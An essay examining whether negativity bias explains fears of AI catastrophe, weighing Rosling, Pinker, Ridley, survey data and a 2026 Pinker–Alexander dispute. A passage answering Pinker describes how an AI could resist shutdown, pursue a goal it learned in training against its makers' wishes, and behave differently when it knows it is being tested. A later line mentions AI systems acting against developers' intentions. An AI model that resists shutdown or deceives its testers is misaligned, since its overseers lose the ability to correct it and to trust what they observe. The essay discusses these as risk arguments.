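The best-known argument that gloomy news produces false beliefs comes from Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor and professor of international health, who wrote *Factfulness* (2018) with his son and daughter-in-law. In an excerpt published as *Why Things Are Better Than You Think* (2018), Rosling describes a "negativity instinct", a tendency to notice the bad more than the good. He traces it to three sources: people forget how bad the past was, journalists and activists report setbacks and ignore slow improvement, and many people feel it is heartless to say things are getting better while others still suffer.

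Rosling reports that a majority of people surveyed in 30 countries thought the world was getting worse. That question is too vague to have a correct answer, and the third explanation he gives for this pessimism suggests that some respondents were expressing concern for others more than a belief about trends. His factual questions are better evidence. Over 20 years, the share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from 29% to 9%. When people were offered three answers, fewer than 10% in most countries chose "almost halved", although a third would have chosen it by guessing. In the United States the figure was 5%, according to an excerpt in Quick and Dirty Tips' *Factfulness*.

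People who score below chance are systematically wrong, but the cause may be out-of-date knowledge rather than a negativity instinct. Rosling's highly educated audiences most often put world life expectancy at 60, when it was 72. As he notes, 60 would have been correct in 1973. When the world is improving, out-of-date answers look pessimistic. And 86% of people correctly chose the gloomy answer to his question about climate change.

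Critics have also objected to Rosling's choice of indicators. Christian Berggren, a Swedish professor of industrial management, complained in 2018 that *Factfulness* has many graphs of bad things declining and good things increasing but none of bad things increasing. The excerpt's text mentions overfishing, rising seas and the return of terrorism, but all 16 charts it introduces show improvements. To judge whether the world is getting better overall, a reader would need some way to decide which trends to count and how to weigh a fall in poverty against a rise in the risk of war, which a set of encouraging charts can't provide.

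Rosling thought some worry was still justified. He compared the world to a premature baby in an incubator, whose condition can be improving and still critical, and he called himself a "possibilist", someone who neither hopes nor fears without reason. The book names five global risks that people should worry about, which Psychiatry Resource's *Book Review* lists as a pandemic, financial collapse, a third world war, climate change and extreme poverty. AI isn't among them, but this is only weak evidence that he would have dismissed AI doom, since he died in 2017, before the systems that prompted most of the current worry existed. The list does show that his argument about the negativity instinct is compatible with taking some global catastrophes very seriously.

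None of these surveys shows that news caused the mistakes. A 2024 Pew survey of Americans, cited by Our World in Data, allows a more direct comparison. Of those who often followed local crime news, 33% were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But people who live in dangerous places or are already anxious have more reason to follow crime news, so concern could be leading people to the news instead. The long-run figures are more suggestive. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over that period.

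Experiments can separate cause from effect, and at least one offers little support for the charge. In the second study of *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion* (2025), a negative news video clearly worsened people's mood, while a neutral one didn't. But watching negative news didn't make people less willing to take risks or to accept gambles with unknown odds. The study measured choices, so it doesn't show whether the negative news raised people's estimates of danger.

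### Optimism about oneself

Researchers have also written extensively about optimism bias, the tendency to expect one's own future to go better than the evidence suggests. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely.

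For *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery, told them the average risk, and asked again. People changed their estimates more after good news (an average lower than their estimate) than after bad news. If that is how people generally learn about danger, frightening news should affect their beliefs less than reassuring news. The charge that negativity bias inflates fear of AI catastrophe depends on the opposite being true.

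But the evidence for optimism bias has problems too. Suppose that 5% of people will get a disease and everyone knows who. Then 95% will correctly say that their risk is below average, and the group will look optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. Harris and Hahn made this kind of objection to Weinstein's method in 2011. *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) criticised the updating experiments. Someone with no family history of a disease may have good reason to put her risk at 10% when the average is 30%. If she already knew the average, hearing it again gives her no reason to change her estimate, but the original method would count her as ignoring bad news.

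Shah and colleagues showed with simulations that unbiased people could appear to update optimistically, and they found no evidence of an optimistic bias in five experiments. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the effect survived further tests. The dispute is a warning to both sides, because it shows how hard it is to establish that someone's estimate is biased even for diseases with known rates, and AI catastrophe has no known rate.

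People are often gloomy about the world but fairly content with their own surroundings. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 63% of Americans called crime in the country extremely or very serious, but only 17% said so of crime in their own area. News is a natural explanation, because people see their own area for themselves but learn about the rest of the country from the media. Extinction is a distant, global event of the kind people tend to be gloomy about, but it would also kill the person estimating its likelihood, and optimism about their own life should lower that estimate.

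### What is known about AI

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published before ChatGPT's release, Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of New York Times articles and found that discussion of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of it had grown. More recent alarmist coverage has often raised existential themes, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which cites a study of British headlines.

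Hoes and Gilardi also ran the most useful experiments on how such coverage affects readers. Their three online studies in 2024 had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

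The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. So doom headlines can change opinions modestly, at least for a few minutes. The capability question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so a higher rating could mean that people thought a catastrophe was possible but not probable.

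Participants' overall views count more strongly against the charge, because they rated existential catastrophe as less likely than either AI's immediate harms or its benefits. If negativity bias controlled these judgments, we might expect the worst outcome to dominate them. A change of opinion after reading a headline is also not necessarily an error, because some people may have been hearing an argument for the first time.

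*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew report published in 2025, found that 51% of Americans surveyed in August 2024 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 17% expected its effect on the country over the next 20 years to be positive. More expected AI to harm them personally (43%) than to benefit them (24%). People are usually optimistic about their own lives and pessimistic about society, but here they were pessimistic about both, so distorted news about distant places is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Someone can expect to lose a job to AI without expecting it to end humanity, though, so these figures can't be read as support for predictions of AI doom.

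No known study links negativity bias, as measured in individuals, to belief in AI doom. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but none tested this link. The obvious study would measure people's reactions to good and bad news unrelated to AI, then check whether those with the strongest negativity bias give higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Fournier, Soroka and Nir did something similar for politics in *Negativity biases and political ideology*. They tested earlier American findings that people who react more strongly to negative things hold more conservative views, and found no consistent link across 17 countries.

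## The charge against AI doom, and the replies

No study links negativity bias to belief in AI doom, so critics have had to rely on argument to make the charge. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes it in a 2018 essay for the Globe and Mail, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He explains why people are gloomy about the future and, separately, gives reasons for thinking that AI won't kill them. Only the second argument is about AI, though the two are easily confused.

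### Pinker's explanation and his arguments

When someone puts the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe at 0.01 or 0.0001, Pinker takes the number as a measure of how confident that person feels, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters. He thinks negativity bias inflates that feeling, and so does availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Hollywood has made more than 250 films about the end of the world, which presumably make catastrophe easier to imagine. People also tend to regard those who predict disaster as serious and those who stay calm as naive.

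Even if all of this psychology is correct, it applies to fear of nuclear war and climate change at least as well as to fear of AI, and Pinker calls those two threats real and nowhere near solved. He must therefore be using something else to tell real threats from imaginary ones.

He makes two direct arguments about AI. The first addresses the fear that AI will seek power. He says that people confuse intelligence with dominance. In his view, the two occur together in humans because of how humans evolved, but a designed intelligence needn't want to rule anyone. The second addresses the fear that AI will do terrible harm by pursuing some goal too literally. He says that this story requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that is a genius but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant.

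Researchers who worry about AI have answers to both of Pinker's arguments. A system could resist being switched off without any drive to dominate, because being off would make almost any goal harder to achieve. It could also understand exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue a different goal it had picked up in training. Testing helps less if a system can tell when it is being tested. Pinker's arguments therefore fall well short of ruling out a catastrophe, though these answers don't show that one is likely.

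Pinker makes a stronger point about the harm false alarms can do. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist, and notes that the Bush administration used the mere possibility of an Iraqi nuclear weapon to justify invading Iraq. He also cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the grim outlook meant they should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The smoke detector principle justifies frequent false alarms only when responding to them does little harm, which was not true of invading Iraq. This is a reason to choose precautions carefully, but it doesn't affect how probable the danger is.

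### Rewards for gloom

The British science writer Matt Ridley gives a more social explanation in *The Rational Optimist* (2010). He argues that trade and specialisation let people combine each other's ideas, and that pessimists go wrong by projecting a problem forward without the inventions people will make in response. He adds that people honour pessimists anyway. His best example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and won a MacArthur "genius" fellowship in 1990.

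If gloomy forecasts are rewarded, people will make a lot of them, including many bad ones, which is a decent reason not to be impressed by their number. But with AI, there is also a lot of money on the optimistic side. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, the only one of deep learning's three "godfathers" who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Dismissing LeCun's view for that reason would be as unfair as dismissing Ehrlich's because of a prize.

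The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, published the plainest statement of the charge. Its *How 'Negativity Bias' Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that negativity bias connects all the facets of "AI doomism". It defines the bias as a tendency to look for problems "whether they exist or not" and traces it to the African savannah, where anxious people were more likely to survive.

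This definition is quite different from the one psychologists use, and it assumes that the extra weight is an error. The post's other support is Adam Smith's remark that pain is nearly always more pungent than the corresponding pleasure, which concerns how bad things feel, not how often they happen. The post deals mainly with worries about jobs, where it acknowledges that many people are likely to suffer real disruption, and doesn't discuss any argument that AI could cause extinction. It explicitly applies the charge to AI but gives no evidence that the bias has raised anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

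### The record of past alarms

The argument from history is that people have panicked about one technology after another, the technologies turned out fine, and AI is the latest. This argument doesn't depend on psychology. Schlott (2026) gives a recent version in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, using history as a guide to a time that feels unprecedented.

The psychologist Amy Orben described the pattern in 2020 as a "Sisyphean cycle" of technology panics. In 1941, for example, an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In Orben's account, such worries lead politicians to ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology, and a new technology arrives before they finish. Orben mainly objects to the wasted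 research. Her account doesn't show that every fear in the cycle was false, and fears about children's listening habits are a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

Failed predictions of mass death are a closer comparison to predictions of AI catastrophe. The famine Ehrlich predicted didn't come, and Pinker credits better farming, the spread of democracy and falling birth rates. Some of the better farming came from people who shared Ehrlich's alarm, such as the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Ehrlich's prediction was still wrong, because he had said that the deaths would come despite any crash programme begun at the time.

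Pinker's favourite example is the year-2000 bug. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned that computers would fail when 99 became 00. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing happened. One reply is that the repairs worked, but Pinker says that many countries and small businesses did not prepare and had no problems either. That is good evidence the worst predictions were wrong, although places that relied less on old computers had less to fix.

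He dismisses the bug too quickly. He supposes that a program would crash by dividing by zero, and says nobody explained why it would do that. But a program that only subtracts one date from another can also go wrong. In 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and the hospital gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

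Other predicted disasters were averted because people acted on the warnings. Pinker himself lists the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with, which it did by phasing out the chemicals responsible. People also ignored some warnings, which led to great harm. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999.

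The most systematic check on the historical argument is a 2013 review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, published by the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found only four clear ones, including the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the artificial sweetener saccharin. Most of the others were real risks, unsettled questions, or alarms that had led to no regulation. An optimist can fairly object to that last category, because a warning can be mistaken even if regulators ignore it. So the true number of false alarms is probably higher than four, but the review shows that people compile such lists carelessly.

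Past warnings of human extinction raise a further difficulty, because only survivors can look them up, and survivors will find that all of them failed. Ridley saw this problem and compared it to the joke about a man falling from a skyscraper who thinks all is well so far. Still, most disasters leave survivors. If new technologies were often catastrophic, history should contain many disasters that killed millions without killing everyone, but most of the technologies people have feared caused no such disaster.

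### What one more alarm is worth

Optimists can also reply that people risk very little by raising an alarm, as Ehrlich's career suggests, and that a long record of false alarms should make people trust the next one less. This is right, but a calculation shows how much less they should trust it.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 new technologies would cause a catastrophe, and that people raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones.

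| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 |
| Safe | 294 | 686 |

Of the 312 alarms, 294 are false, which is a terrible record. The other 18, about 6%, are correct, so hearing an alarm should still roughly triple a listener's estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous.

If people raise alarms more readily, and do so for 60% of the safe technologies, the figure drops to 3%. If negativity bias is so strong that people raise the alarm 90% of the time whatever the facts are, there are 900 alarms, 18 of them real, and the probability is 2%, the same as before any alarm. Such an alarm is not evidence of danger or of safety. It could push the probability below 2% only if people were less likely to raise it for dangerous technologies than for safe ones.

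So proving that fear of AI doom is entirely a product of bias would show that the fear should be ignored, but not that AI is safe, or even that 2% is too high. That starting figure has to come from other evidence, such as how AI systems work or how often new technologies have caused catastrophes. The historical record can lower the figure, which is probably the best use of the record. The calculation also leaves out the reasons people give when they warn about AI, which a listener can check directly.

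### Biases that hide a catastrophe

Bias can also make people too calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known proponents of AI doom, listed such biases in a 2008 chapter on how people judge global risks. He included availability, which Pinker blames for excessive fear, as a cause of neglect. People on flood plains prepare for the worst flood they remember, and nobody remembers an extinction. He also included scope neglect, as seen in an experiment where people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If concern grows this slowly with the number of victims, the death of everyone will get far less attention than its size deserves.

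At least one item on Yudkowsky's list counts against his side. People often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, although each added detail can only make the story less likely. In a 1982 experiment, professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations as more probable than a break in relations for any reason.

*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025, is open to this objection. Its month-by-month story ends, in one version, with AI releasing biological weapons. The story's vividness should not persuade anyone, but a catastrophe could happen in many ways other than the one it describes.

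Nobody knows whether the biases toward fearing AI catastrophe are stronger than the biases toward neglecting it. Yudkowsky advised showing that an opponent has the facts wrong before explaining the psychology behind the error, because if the facts are right, the psychology doesn't matter. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from.

The philosopher Torres challenged the accuracy of *Enlightenment Now* in a 2019 Salon article that accused Pinker of misleading readers about existential threats. According to *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a post hostile to the article on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the alleged errors were mainly quotations that Torres said misrepresented the views of the people quoted, some of whom Torres had contacted. The post attributed the disagreements over AI to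 differences of opinion. If Torres was right about the quotations, readers should be wary of Pinker's account of what other people think. But his arguments about intelligence and dominance would be no weaker, just as the arguments for AI doom are no weaker if the people making them are anxious.

### Are the worried experts pessimists?

Many AI researchers see some risk of catastrophe but think AI is more likely to turn out well than badly. If they simply saw the worst in everything, they should expect it to turn out badly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

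The typical estimate is not very high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It also reports answers to a similar question from the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk, where the median was between 40% and 60%. That audience had chosen to attend, and a result can depend a lot on who turns up.

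The same worry applies to the researchers, since only about 15% of those invited took part. Grace answers critics of her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust and credible the survey is. Concern shows no sign of fading in a newer survey of 1,580 researchers, run in 2024. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

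The survey estimates are shaky. In the 2023 survey, one group was asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, and its median estimate was 10%. That is double the figure for extinction or disempowerment from any kind of AI advance, though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Pinker is right that such answers partly reflect a feeling, but the survey gives little evidence that the feeling is general gloom.

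Some of the most prominent worriers don't fit that description either. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the other two godfathers of deep learning, spent decades building the technology before they began warning about it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry, and has written at length about the diseases AI could cure. Even in the fatal version of *AI 2027*, AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before it kills everyone. None of this rules out a bias that affects only judgments of the worst outcomes, which would be hard to detect with a survey.

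### The quarrel of late 2026

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". He also repeated an argument unrelated to bias. He says intelligence isn't a quantity of power that can be increased without limit, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

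Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much, and notes that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander clearly wins the argument about how capable AI would become, but Pinker's failed predictions don't show whether a more capable AI would turn against people.

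Pinker returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which criticizes Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, quotes Pinker's description of such odds as "moods with decimal points". This criticism applies equally to low estimates, since calling the chance negligible also expresses a mood if nobody can measure it. Robbins also observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, so they are much closer on policy than their language suggests.

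In his 2020 book *Humankind*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman blamed negativity bias and the news for people's low opinion of human nature. Yet in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he turns the argument from past failures against the sceptics. He reports that the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and found all but one wrong. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, made two bold predictions about 2026 in a 2021 essay, and both came true. He predicted that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of regular users and that AI agents would go online and carry out tasks without human help.

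Ridley and Bregman both argue from how past predictions turned out, but they reach opposite conclusions because they count different predictions. Ridley counts forecasts of disaster, most of which failed, while Bregman counts forecasts of AI progress, where the people who expected a lot were right. The two successful predictions Bregman cites for Kokotajlo were not about disasters, and Zitron's failed ones were about products and profits. Bregman also compares one especially good forecaster with one especially bad one, which isn't a fair sample of the two sides.

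Bregman has stronger evidence in a recent investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent research group. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. This makes the early part of *AI 2027* more credible, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The later part, in which the systems turn out to be disloyal, needs separate evidence. Recent incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions may provide some. People should judge those incidents by what the systems did and why, regardless of the temperament of those who find them alarming.

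Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds it ludicrous that Bregman predicts armageddon and then tells people to call their representatives, protest and donate. That complaint would be fair against someone certain of doom, but calling a representative is a fairly sensible response for someone who thinks the chance is 5%. The argument for optimism has also continued in a Vox piece by Eric Levitz, which RealClearPolitics listed on 2 December as *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers*.

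At least one proposal would let the record count against AI doom without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggested that members of LessWrong, a forum where many people take AI doom seriously, should reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine suspected that talk of the threat might keep seeming to escalate without getting anywhere. AI's abilities have already changed too much to meet their part of the condition, but the proposal also covers how people talk about the danger. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today".
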